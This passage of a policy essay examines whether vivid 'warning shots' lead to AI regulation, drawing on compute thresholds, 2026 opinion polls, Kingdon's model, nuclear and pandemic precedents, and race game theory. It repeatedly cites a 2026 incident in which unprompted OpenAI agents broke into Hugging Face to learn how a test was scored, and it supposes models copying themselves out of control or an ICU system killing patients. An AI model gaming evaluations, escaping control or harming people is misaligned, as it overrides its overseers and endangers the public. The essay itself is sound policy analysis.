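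New York's RAISE Act sets a different kind of threshold. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to do that many. From January, developers of these models will have to publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year will also have to register with the state and publish a safety framework.

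Officials can check computing records and accounts, so there is less to argue about with a computing threshold than with one based on a dangerous ability. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Anthropic's weapons threshold is much more closely tied to the danger, but it is also much harder to measure.

### Proposals for a purpose-built alarm

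Some people who accept Yudkowsky's argument that AI has no fire alarm have proposed making one. The alarm in a 2023 proposal would detect that AGI was close, reach as many people as possible through the media, and be simple enough for anyone to understand. It was modeled on the Doomsday Clock and would give a single date on which to expect AGI, defined in no more than one sentence. On this view, evaluators such as METR could not fill this role because hardly anyone outside the field heard from them.

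METR's graph has since become famous, so that last point is less convincing now. But the date is the weaker part of the plan, because experts do not agree on what AGI is, let alone when it will arrive. By the proposal's own account, nobody would know how well the alarm worked until it was too late. Such an alarm would probably get attention, as the Doomsday Clock does, but it would be just as hard to defend against a hostile expert.

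Thresholds agreed in advance are a more modest warning signal, and people who recommend them often cite ozone. They say that the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators, and that governments should likewise make certain AI capability benchmarks legally binding.

The delegates who negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 had no agreed measurement of harm, but they could measure and control the tonnes of each chemical that a country produced and consumed, weighted by how much ozone the chemical destroys. Governments came closer to an agreed measurement of harm by 1990, when they knew how far chlorine in the atmosphere had to fall for the ozone hole to close. The treaty's early success is therefore an argument for measuring something that AI companies do, such as how much computing power they use, even before anyone can measure the danger.

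### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

Companies write their own thresholds and can rewrite them. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passes the same threshold without them. This is understandable, since one cautious company might achieve little by falling behind, but it lets the least careful developer weaken everyone's promises.

Companies also judge whether they have reached the threshold, and outsiders may lack the evidence to check, as with Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A false alarm loses the company money and credibility, so when the evidence is unclear, it has a reason to decide that it hasn't reached the threshold.

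A vague threshold can undermine cooperation even among people who want to cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avert a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough. A clear threshold might therefore be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. One such emergency could be a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself, a case current policies do not clearly cover. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. This would make promises harder to abandon quietly, though a government would first have to create the registry and persuade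 companies to take part.

The public would probably not notice any of this. "Anthropic Activates Stricter Security Standard" is a dull headline, and few people could say what the standard requires. Public attention matters less if the aim is to persuade officials. The cost-benefit analysis that influenced Washington in 1987 was hardly vivid either, but officials already had reasons to read it, including an ongoing negotiation. A threshold can specify when officials should act, but they would still need some other reason to do so.

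The ozone treaty required governments to review its controls at least every four years from 1990, using assessments by panels of experts. It had no trigger that tightened the controls automatically when ozone fell to a certain level. After a review, governments could vote to speed up the cuts for chemicals the treaty already covered, and the vote bound every member without a new treaty. Some of the technical experts came from industry, so commercial interests had some influence on the panels, but no producer could decide alone whether the evidence justified action.

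AI has the beginnings of such a system. The International AI Safety Report resembles the ozone treaty's scientific assessments, but governments are not required to reconsider their rules when it comes out. METR's reviews look at particular models in more detail, but they happen only when a company invites METR to do them.

| Feature | Incident counts | Thresholds agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
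| Measurable | Partly: totals change with press coverage and method | Partly: computing power is measurable, but dangerous ability needs judgement |
| Visible | Weakly: the databases are public, but the most serious official reports are confidential | Weakly: specialists write them for other specialists |
| Personal | Partly: many entries describe scams and fake images that affect ordinary people | No |
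| Attributable | Partly: entries usually name a system, but many rest on allegations | Mostly: a particular model crosses the line, though its developer may dispute this |
| Timely | Too late for the harm counted, though near misses can give warning | Yes, if developers test early enough and the line is low enough |
| Actionable | Weakly: a total suggests no particular remedy | Yes, if someone can enforce the agreed response |

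Governments could agree in advance on a threshold for an incident count. For example, a third confirmed escape from a test environment in one year could bring in outside investigators at every large developer. This would give the count a consequence, which it now lacks, but it would also give every developer a reason to search less thoroughly for a third escape.

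## Whether vivid signals lead to public support and law

People who want an ozone hole for AI usually assume that a vivid signal would worry the public, that worried voters would make the danger a priority, and that governments would then pass laws. American polls from 2026 help test the first two steps, because some were taken before the Hugging Face break-in and some after. Nuclear accidents and pandemics are better evidence for the third, since governments have had years to respond to them.

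### From signal to concern

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans said they were worried that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University reported on 30 September that 73 per cent of adults were concerned about this, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

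The phrase "could potentially threaten" covers even small risks, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can truthfully say that it concerns them. When Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers concerned people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Either could be catastrophic, so this does not contradict the 73 per cent. But nobody told the agents in the Hugging Face break-in to attack, so the break-in is mainly evidence for the danger from autonomous agents, which fewer people chose.

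Concern has probably grown since 2023. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. Quinnipiac's result was 30 points higher, which is too large a difference to be sampling error, but the two pollsters asked different questions. Gallup has repeated the same question, and the share of Americans who said AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026.

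Even people's answers about whether AI does more harm or good depend on the choices they are given. In 2026, 52 per cent told Gallup that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which was one of the choices offered. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 53 per cent expected more harm.

Polls show no clear effect of the July break-in on opinion about the speed of AI development. In February, 63 per cent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent on a similar question. After the break-in, the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of them said AI was developing too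 fast, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

The February and September figures are almost identical, but 16 per cent of Pew's February respondents were not sure. Among those with an opinion, 75 per cent said "too quickly" in February (63 out of 84), compared with about 65 per cent in September. Different wording could explain that apparent fall, or even hide a small rise. The polls do show that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast before any of them had heard of the break-in.

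Other events may have caused as much concern that autumn. Landymore reports that, shortly before the Politico poll came out, a researcher left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American developers to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed him. Only 26 per cent of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders were giving such warnings as a marketing stunt, although 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's had little or no trust in those leaders. The two results are compatible, because people can distrust an executive and still believe him when he says his own product is dangerous.

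Greater concern has not clearly brought greater support for a pause. Roussel and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of people backed a six-month pause in 2023. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development outright, a more drastic proposal than a six-month pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

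AI has therefore become a widespread worry without an emblem that everyone recognises. That weakens the argument that people need a signal like the ozone hole before they will worry. An emblem might still help them agree on what the danger is. Public concern about the ozone layer focused on one family of gases and one disease, whereas concern about AI covers many things at once. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A law requiring companies to contain their experimental models would not address that fear.

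### From concern to priority

Poll results look very different when AI has to compete with other subjects. Every month, Gallup asks Americans an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the category closest to AI, the advancement of computers and technology, never received more than 1 per cent from April to September 2026. By comparison, 26 per cent named the government and 17 per cent the cost of living.

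AI does no better when pollsters include it in a list of issues than when they ask an open question, which may understate concern because people mention whatever comes to mind first. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1 per cent chose AI. In June, Echelon Insights (2026) also found that 1 per cent considered it the biggest issue facing the country. Adding people's second choices raised the figure to 4 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the cost of living.

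Both of those surveys came before the break-in, but Gallup's monthly figures also cover the months after it. Rounding could hide a small rise, because 1 per cent of a 1,000-person sample is only ten people, and a few more or fewer would not change the published figure. But there was no surge, even in September, when the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for a slowdown.

AI also ranks below several other threats when people consider what might cause human extinction. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three likely causes. Sixteen per cent included robots or AI, compared with 55 per cent for nuclear war and 34 per cent for climate change. Pandemics and asteroids also ranked above AI. Quinnipiac's poll came a year later, so opinion may have changed. But the same person could easily leave AI off YouGov's list and still tell Quinnipiac that AI was a concern,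 because Quinnipiac's question didn't require choosing AI over other threats.

The main difference between agreeing with a pollster and caring about a subject is that caring means giving something up, for example by spending an evening at a public meeting or voting against one's usual party. Quinnipiac's question on regulation did include a drawback, and 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But slower development would mostly burden the companies, and respondents did not have to choose between safety standards and cheaper groceries.

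In the November midterm elections, about four in ten voters considered the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Saad (2026) had reported the week before, in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. AI did affect the elections through data centres, which big majorities of voters opposed in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But many of those voters were worried about bills, which are a cost-of-living issue.

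Politicians seem to have understood this well before election day. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. Ninety-three per cent included inflation and the cost of living, and 6 per cent included AI or data centres.

Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district and 1 per cent of them, or 3,000, care about AI more than any other issue. If four in five of these back the candidate with the stricter AI policy, that candidate gains a net 1,800 votes. This could decide a very close race, but a candidate would usually gain far more votes by persuading a slightly larger share of the people worried about prices.

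Voters who do care about AI also have trouble deciding which party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 per cent agreed with neither party's AI policies. This helps people who want a law, because voters do not yet see AI safety as the other party's cause, though that may be changing. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, AP-NORC's figures were 76 and 54 per cent. Differences in the polls' methods may explain part of the change, but Donald Trump had also spoken out against slowing AI down.

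AI's low ranking among public concerns does not prevent legislation. California and New York passed laws on children's use of chatbots in the same autumn that hardly anyone in the country called AI the biggest problem. Legislatures deal with many subjects that few voters would name, and on those subjects public opinion mostly limits what politicians can safely do. When 86 per cent of people support safety standards, a senator has little to fear from voters for backing a bill that sets them or for quietly letting it die. This gives companies and small organised groups more influence over the outcome.

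The second step may therefore matter less than campaigners assume for a modest law, such as one requiring audits. It would matter much more for a law that imposed visible costs on voters or that the president strongly opposed.

### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave a different account of how subjects reach a government's agenda. In his model, three streams flow largely independently.

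1. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, because of an alarming statistic, a disaster or the failure of an existing policy.
2. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years, and argue about which are workable and affordable.
3. In the political stream, the public mood changes, elections bring in new people, and interest groups gain or lose strength.

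Major change becomes possible when the three come together and open a policy window. Windows are short, so somebody has to be ready to connect the problem with a proposal. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They often have a solution before they find a problem to attach it to. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, drafted their bill before the break-in they later cited became public.

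On this model, a vivid signal directly affects only the problem stream. It can also improve the public mood for a law, but it cannot supply the proposal. By December 2026, the policy stream for AI was fairly full, with three major federal proposals and several state laws to copy. The political stream was mixed. The leaders of some AI companies wanted a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but Trump opposed one because he feared that China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, though few of them ranked the subject high enough to put much pressure on him. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63 per cent of voters lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that had hardly changed since 2023.

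Kingdon's model explains laws better than it predicts them. After the fact, it could easily explain either why Congress passed one of the bills in 2027 (the break-in opened a window) or why it passed none (the politics were unfavourable). The model is still useful as a warning against relying on the signal alone.

### Disasters that led to treaties and disasters that did not

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station, detected abnormal radiation two days later. About five months after the explosion, governments agreed on two binding conventions. One requires countries to give early warning of a nuclear accident that might affect others, and the second covers help between countries after an accident.

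They could move that quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed. It had nuclear experts and people who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was a member. Without it, Cold War governments would first have had to agree on who should host the talks and whose experts to trust. The conventions were also narrow, dealing with what countries do after an accident. A binding treaty on reactor safety followed only in 1994.

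The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale for nuclear events. The IAEA still existed, and the source of the radiation was clear. But this time governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Most of the fallout had landed in Japan or the Pacific, and governments had already filled the most obvious gap in the law after Chernobyl by creating a duty to warn other countries.

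COVID-19 did far more harm than either accident, and the response took much longer. Two earlier outbreaks had served as warnings. Governments strengthened the existing rules on reporting disease after SARS in 2003, but they made no new binding agreement after the Ebola epidemic of 2014. In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which they finished in 2025 without the United States. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, and it left disagreements about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens unresolved.

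Researchers who compared Chernobyl, COVID-19, the ozone hole and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident suggest that a warning is most likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to the three disasters and to the Hugging Face break-in.

| Condition | Chernobyl | Fukushima | COVID-19 | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert institution can already bring countries together | Yes: the IAEA | Yes: the IAEA | Yes: the WHO | No: AI has expert reports and summits, but no equivalent body |
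| The cause is clear | Yes: a Soviet reactor | Yes: a Japanese reactor | No: governments dispute the origin of the virus | Mostly: OpenAI admitted that its agents did it |
| The harm crosses borders | Yes: fallout over much of Europe | Only slightly | Yes: almost everywhere | Only slightly |
| Countries' political interests align | Yes: pressure from neighbours met a new Soviet policy of openness | Partly: less pressure from abroad | No: rivalry between the United States and China, and competition for vaccines | No: American officials fear falling behind China |
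| A solution is ready | Yes: simple duties to warn and assist | Partly: mostly improvements to existing rules | Partly: cooperation on vaccines, but no agreement on sharing them | Partly: audits and incident reports |
| Result | Two binding conventions in about five months | A non-binding plan | A treaty after more than three years of talks | No international agreement so far |

The pattern is plausible, but so few cases cannot establish it. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and there are only a handful of disasters to compare. The researchers also chose cases that people often cite in discussions of AI, and these may not be typical. Once governments have signed an agreement, observers tend to decide that political interests were aligned, so this condition is hard to distinguish from success. The condition that "a solution is ready" cannot require a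 finished solution, because most substitutes for CFCs were still in development when governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

Governments also agreed to the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before anything had gone badly wrong in Antarctica or in space. Treaties therefore do not always require a disaster first, although fewer companies stood to lose money from those two treaties than from limits on AI.

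Unlike nuclear power at the time of Chernobyl, AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. If an AI system caused a disaster in several countries next year, governments would have to set up such a body afterwards, which would probably take years. They could start building one before a disaster happens. A treaty agreed quickly would probably be narrow. The AI equivalent of the Chernobyl conventions would be a duty to tell other countries when a dangerous system has escaped, which would be worth having but would not stop anyone from building such a system.

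### How fear could change what rivals want

Rivalry with China looks like the hardest condition to satisfy, and Roussel and colleagues have modelled how a change in perceived danger might affect it. In their model, each of two states chooses whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states are closely matched and each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe, both race. If both consider catastrophe bad enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. Between these two cases, each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same.

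A simpler calculation with one state shows how a signal could matter. Say that winning safely is worth 1, catastrophe costs C, and a state that pauses gets nothing. Racing is worthwhile if

0.85 × 1 > 0.15 × C

which is true as long as C is below about 5.7. A government that considers catastrophe three times as bad as winning is good will therefore race. Now suppose a frightening incident convinces it that the risk is 30 per cent. The limit falls to about 2.3 (0.70 / 0.30), and the same government is better off pausing, even though its opinion of how bad a catastrophe would be has not changed.

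Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control of AI is rising, citing expert statements, government actions and opinion polls. The polls are weaker evidence here than they seem, because presidents and party leaders make this decision and may see the danger differently from the public. An incident could also make a government more afraid of its rival. American officials who saw 700 agents break into a company might conclude that AI is too dangerous to build, but they might instead conclude that it is so powerful that the United States must get it before China.

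### Whether people have to be ready for the signal

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think it is a mistake to hope for a warning shot. They object morally to wishing for a disaster, and they argue that an event persuades only people who already have some idea of what it would mean.

One of their examples is an AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units and decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients died. Several thousand people die, but the news arrives one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power failure, another a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on an explanation and stopped following the story. Others doubt the findings or argue about whether doctors should have kept such ill patients alive.

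Parts of this invented scenario resemble the Hugging Face break-in, which was public for over a month before METR's report described the number of agents involved and their apparent goals. People who already understood misalignment could see why it mattered that agents had attacked an outside company to find out how a test was scored, but to others it might have sounded like another data breach.

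ChatGPT is a counterexample, because it prompted public concern and government action without years of public education beforehand. It reached 100 million users in about two months. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The European Union added to its planned AI Act, several countries set up AI safety institutes, and Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park.

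The response was strongest, though, where specialists had already prepared. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so legislators had a draft to amend when ChatGPT appeared. The Bletchley Park summit had no draft treaty to work from and produced only a non-binding declaration. Many of the researchers who signed the open letter had also been thinking about the dangers of AI for years. The response to ChatGPT suggests that a signal can move governments without a prepared public if experts and officials are prepared, which is much easier to arrange than preparing the public.

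A prepared public may matter more later, when attention fades and companies begin to object to the details of a law. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI. Researchers could teach half of a large group of people how AI systems can go wrong, survey the whole group about AI every few months, and compare how the two halves react to the next serious incident and whether they still care a year later.

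What people learn beforehand would also matter. The campaigners recommend explaining the general danger instead of one detailed scenario, because people can mistake a scenario for a prediction. Someone who expects a robot army may not be alarmed by a few hundred software agents trying to find out how a test works.

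## Whether vivid signals distort priorities

A vivid signal can win public support but do harm if it makes people fear the wrong thing or choose a remedy worse than the danger. Some critics say warnings about AI already have this effect. The best evidence comes from terrorism, nuclear power and the space race, because researchers can study how people acted once frightened.

### How people misjudge the size of a danger

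People who don't know how common something is often judge by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) gives earthquake insurance as one example. The share of people who have it rises sharply after an earthquake, then falls steadily as memories fade.

Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls a related mistake "probability neglect". When an outcome is frightening enough, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid some chance of a $20 penalty or of a short, painful electric shock. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent. Payments to avoid the shock depended far less on the probability.

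People can also neglect probability without being afraid. In one study, participants offered to pay about the same amount for insurance whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in ten million. In another, people were told that their chance of dying in a car accident was one in four million per trip, and 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. They seem to have treated the risk as zero, although it adds up over a lifetime of driving.

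Probability neglect can therefore cause complacency as well as panic. Sunstein points out that one person can sensibly ignore a risk of one in 500,000, but a regulator responsible for 200 million people should expect it to harm 400 of them. Similarly, a 0.1 per cent chance that AI would kill all eight billion people would mean an expected loss of eight million lives, so people do not necessarily worry too much about a catastrophe just because it is unlikely.

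Sunstein also makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability, and says it may then be wise to focus on the worst outcome. Catastrophic AI risk is close to such a case, because experts' estimates differ so widely. But this rule doesn't help much when every option has a terrible worst case. An official who fears both losing control of AI and losing a race to China could use it to justify either pausing AI development or speeding it up.

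### Road deaths after 11 September

The psychologist Paul Slovic found that people are especially averse to dangers that could kill many at once. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) calls these "dread risks". Medical errors kill tens of thousands of people a year in American hospitals, but the victims die one at a time, and few people avoid hospitals because of these errors.

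Gigerenzer suspected that fear of another attack like those of 11 September 2001 had led Americans to drive instead of fly. Driving is much more dangerous. A nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles carries about the same risk of death as a 12-mile drive. He estimated the resulting deaths in four steps.

1. Air travel fell by 20 per cent in October 2001 compared with a year earlier, and by 12 per cent in December.
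2. Driving increased, most of all on rural interstate highways, where people make long journeys. Traffic there was 5.2 per cent higher in the last three months of 2001 than a year earlier, after growing by only 1 per cent in the months before the attacks.
3. For the next 12 months, there were more fatal crashes every month than the average for 1996 to 2000. After adjusting for a slight rise earlier in 2001, he counted 1,505 extra crashes.
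4. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives about 1,595 extra deaths. That is six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

Gigerenzer warned that this was an estimate and that he could not rule out every other explanation. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes the dispute that followed. Other researchers pointed out that American driving had grown by an average of 2.9 per cent a year since 1970, so the national increase in late 2001 was normal. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, and suggested that stress was making people near the attacks drive badly. Gigerenzer and a colleague then compared individual states and found that driving had increased most where people had more highways and cars, and that deaths had increased with driving but not with closeness to New York.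 This supports his explanation, but the size of the effect remains uncertain, with estimates for the last three months of 2001 ranging from no significant national increase to more than 1,000 extra deaths.

The effect of avoiding a vivid danger also depends on what people do instead. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards travelled less by train for two months, but they did not drive more and road deaths did not rise. After the London bombings of 2005, people made 7.1 per cent fewer underground journeys than expected and cycled 10.6 per cent more. Ayton and colleagues estimate 214 additional cycling casualties over six months, but found no increase in car casualties.

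AI companies might also respond to public alarm by moving the risk elsewhere. If a law made it much harder to release a powerful model but did not restrict internal use, a company could keep the model internal for longer. The public would feel safer, but internal models can also cause harm. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

### Nuclear power after its accidents

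On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. The United States approved no new commercial reactor until 2012.

The response to the Three Mile Island accident is the standard example of an overreaction, but the accident probably sped up a decline in nuclear power that had already begun. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) describes the harm from the accident as too small to measure, and notes that safety rules were already getting stricter and companies had cancelled many planned plants before it happened.

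The accident also made the remaining plants safer. In December 1979 the American industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which wrote standards, inspected plants and put pressure on poor performers by sharing the results with their peers. Nuclear companies around the world copied this approach after Chernobyl. That accident also led to two international conventions. Three Mile Island led regulators outside the United States to change how they trained operators and planned for emergencies. None of this required anyone to stop building reactors, so supporters of nuclear power can welcome the new safety bodies and still regret the backlash.

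After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors and later reopened some, while Germany decided to close all of its reactors. According to one model's estimate, the radiation will cause 130 additional cancer deaths, too few to detect among other cases. This figure alone does not make the closures a mistake, because a future accident could be worse. Whether they were a mistake also depends on what replaces the lost electricity.

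Suppose a country's reactors would kill an average of five people a year, allowing for the small chance of a major accident, and the coal plants replacing them would kill 500 a year through air pollution. Closing the reactors would then cause 495 more deaths a year. If wind farms that killed almost nobody replaced the reactors instead, closing them would save nearly five lives a year. The public would see the same closures in both cases, and nobody could identify which people the coal pollution had killed.

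Critics of a pause in AI development make a similar argument about medicines that AI would have helped discover. They are right that these lost benefits count even though they are invisible. But people can change their energy policy after a reactor accident, however serious, while some AI catastrophes would leave them no chance to change their AI policy.

Alarm can also spread to an unrelated technology. AI Impacts links mad cow disease, which people caught from infected beef, with the European backlash against genetically modified crops. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but opposition to these crops rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. The link is uncertain because AI Impacts also lists the cloning of Dolly the sheep as an influence, and that became public in the same period, in 1997. But people who had lost trust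 in officials over beef might plausibly have stopped believing them about crops. A scandal over one AI product could similarly increase opposition to another. Even when alarm concerns the right technology, it can lead to the wrong remedy, as Klonick feared would happen after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Sputnik and the race to deploy

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Many Americans concluded that a country able to launch a satellite might soon launch nuclear weapons, though Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett of the US Navy dismissed Sputnik as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Within a year Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

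Before Sputnik, Americans already had evidence of Soviet progress, including an intercontinental missile test in August 1957. Sputnik made them take that evidence seriously, and much of the spending that followed was useful. But they responded by trying to overtake the Soviet Union, because they saw the satellite as a frightening sign of a rival's power. Many AI incidents can also be seen as signs of a rival's power. For example, a model that breaks into well-defended computers is dangerous, but an army would also want it.

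Tan, in the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that even clear evidence of danger may not slow a race. In Tan's model, two states are close to deploying AGI. Deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first state to deploy wins a prize worth V. If it isn't, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. When the winner takes everything, the average payoffs are

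leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines because a state that holds back suffers just as much if its rival's system fails. The two terms therefore cancel when a state compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever V is greater than I / π. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region", where a state will deploy even though it expects to lose by it.

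The table shows both thresholds when deployment costs 8 units.

| Situation | Prize above which a state prefers leading to following | Prize above which deployment is worth its risk |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent chance of safety, catastrophe costs each state 100 | 10 | 35 |
| The same, but the catastrophe costs 200 | 10 | 60 |
| 40 per cent chance of safety, catastrophe costs 100 | 20 | 170 |
| As in the first row, but the follower gets a quarter of the prize | 20 | 47 |

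If a warning shot convinces both states that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the first threshold stays at 10. Tan therefore concludes that warning shots will not slow the race by themselves.

A warning shot could also make the states less confident that their systems are safe. If their confidence falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the first threshold doubles, and a state racing for a prize worth 15 units would stop. Tan treats a warning shot mainly as evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be, but the Hugging Face break-in was more informative about how likely AI systems are to misbehave. This objection matters less if the prize is very large, because a state that expects to win 1,000 units would deploy in either case.

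A warning shot could speed up the race if each state trusts its own system more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 75 per cent. With a catastrophe costing 100, the lowest economic value at which the state would deploy first falls from 10 to 3.75. If the cost doubles, this threshold drops below zero, and the state would deploy a system with no economic value just to stop its rival from going first.

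The result depends most on what happens when a state waits. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy, so waiting cannot prevent a catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states can pause, and greater fear can make pausing the better choice for each. A RAND study that Tan discusses also finds that cooperation can be stable once the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that RAND modelled the choice before the race begins.

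Neither assumption completely fits the events of 2026. The heads of the leading American AI companies called for a joint slowdown, so they evidently thought stopping together was possible. But Trump's fear that a slowdown would help China is close to Tan's assumption.

Tan thinks a warning shot could still work if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could require a developer to post a deposit and forfeit it if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. Removing the suicide region completely would require a deposit of twice each state's loss from the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold for leading. Sharing the prize would also help, because coming second would no longer mean losing everything.

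### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article responding to the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". On this view, stories about extinction distract people from problems such as bias, false information and lost jobs.

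Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. All participants were American except for half of the 3,000 in the second experiment, who were British. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

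Participants who read about extinction came to believe more strongly that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they thought AI slightly more capable of causing such harms. All groups in the third experiment, including the one that had just read about extinction, still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

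One result in the second experiment suggested distraction, as people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi are therefore right that there is no consistent sign of distraction.

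But the experiments measured what people thought immediately after reading headlines. The critics also worry about research money, newspaper space and legislators' time, which are limited in a way that concern is not. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments and says people should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. That goes too far, because a charity with ten employees has to choose what they work on, even if its donors worry about many problems.

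In autumn 2026, California and New York passed laws to protect children from chatbots while members of Congress were drafting bills on the most powerful models. This gives some reassurance that legislators can address both subjects, but different legislatures were involved, so it does not show that one subject never takes time from the other.

### When the predicted disaster does not come

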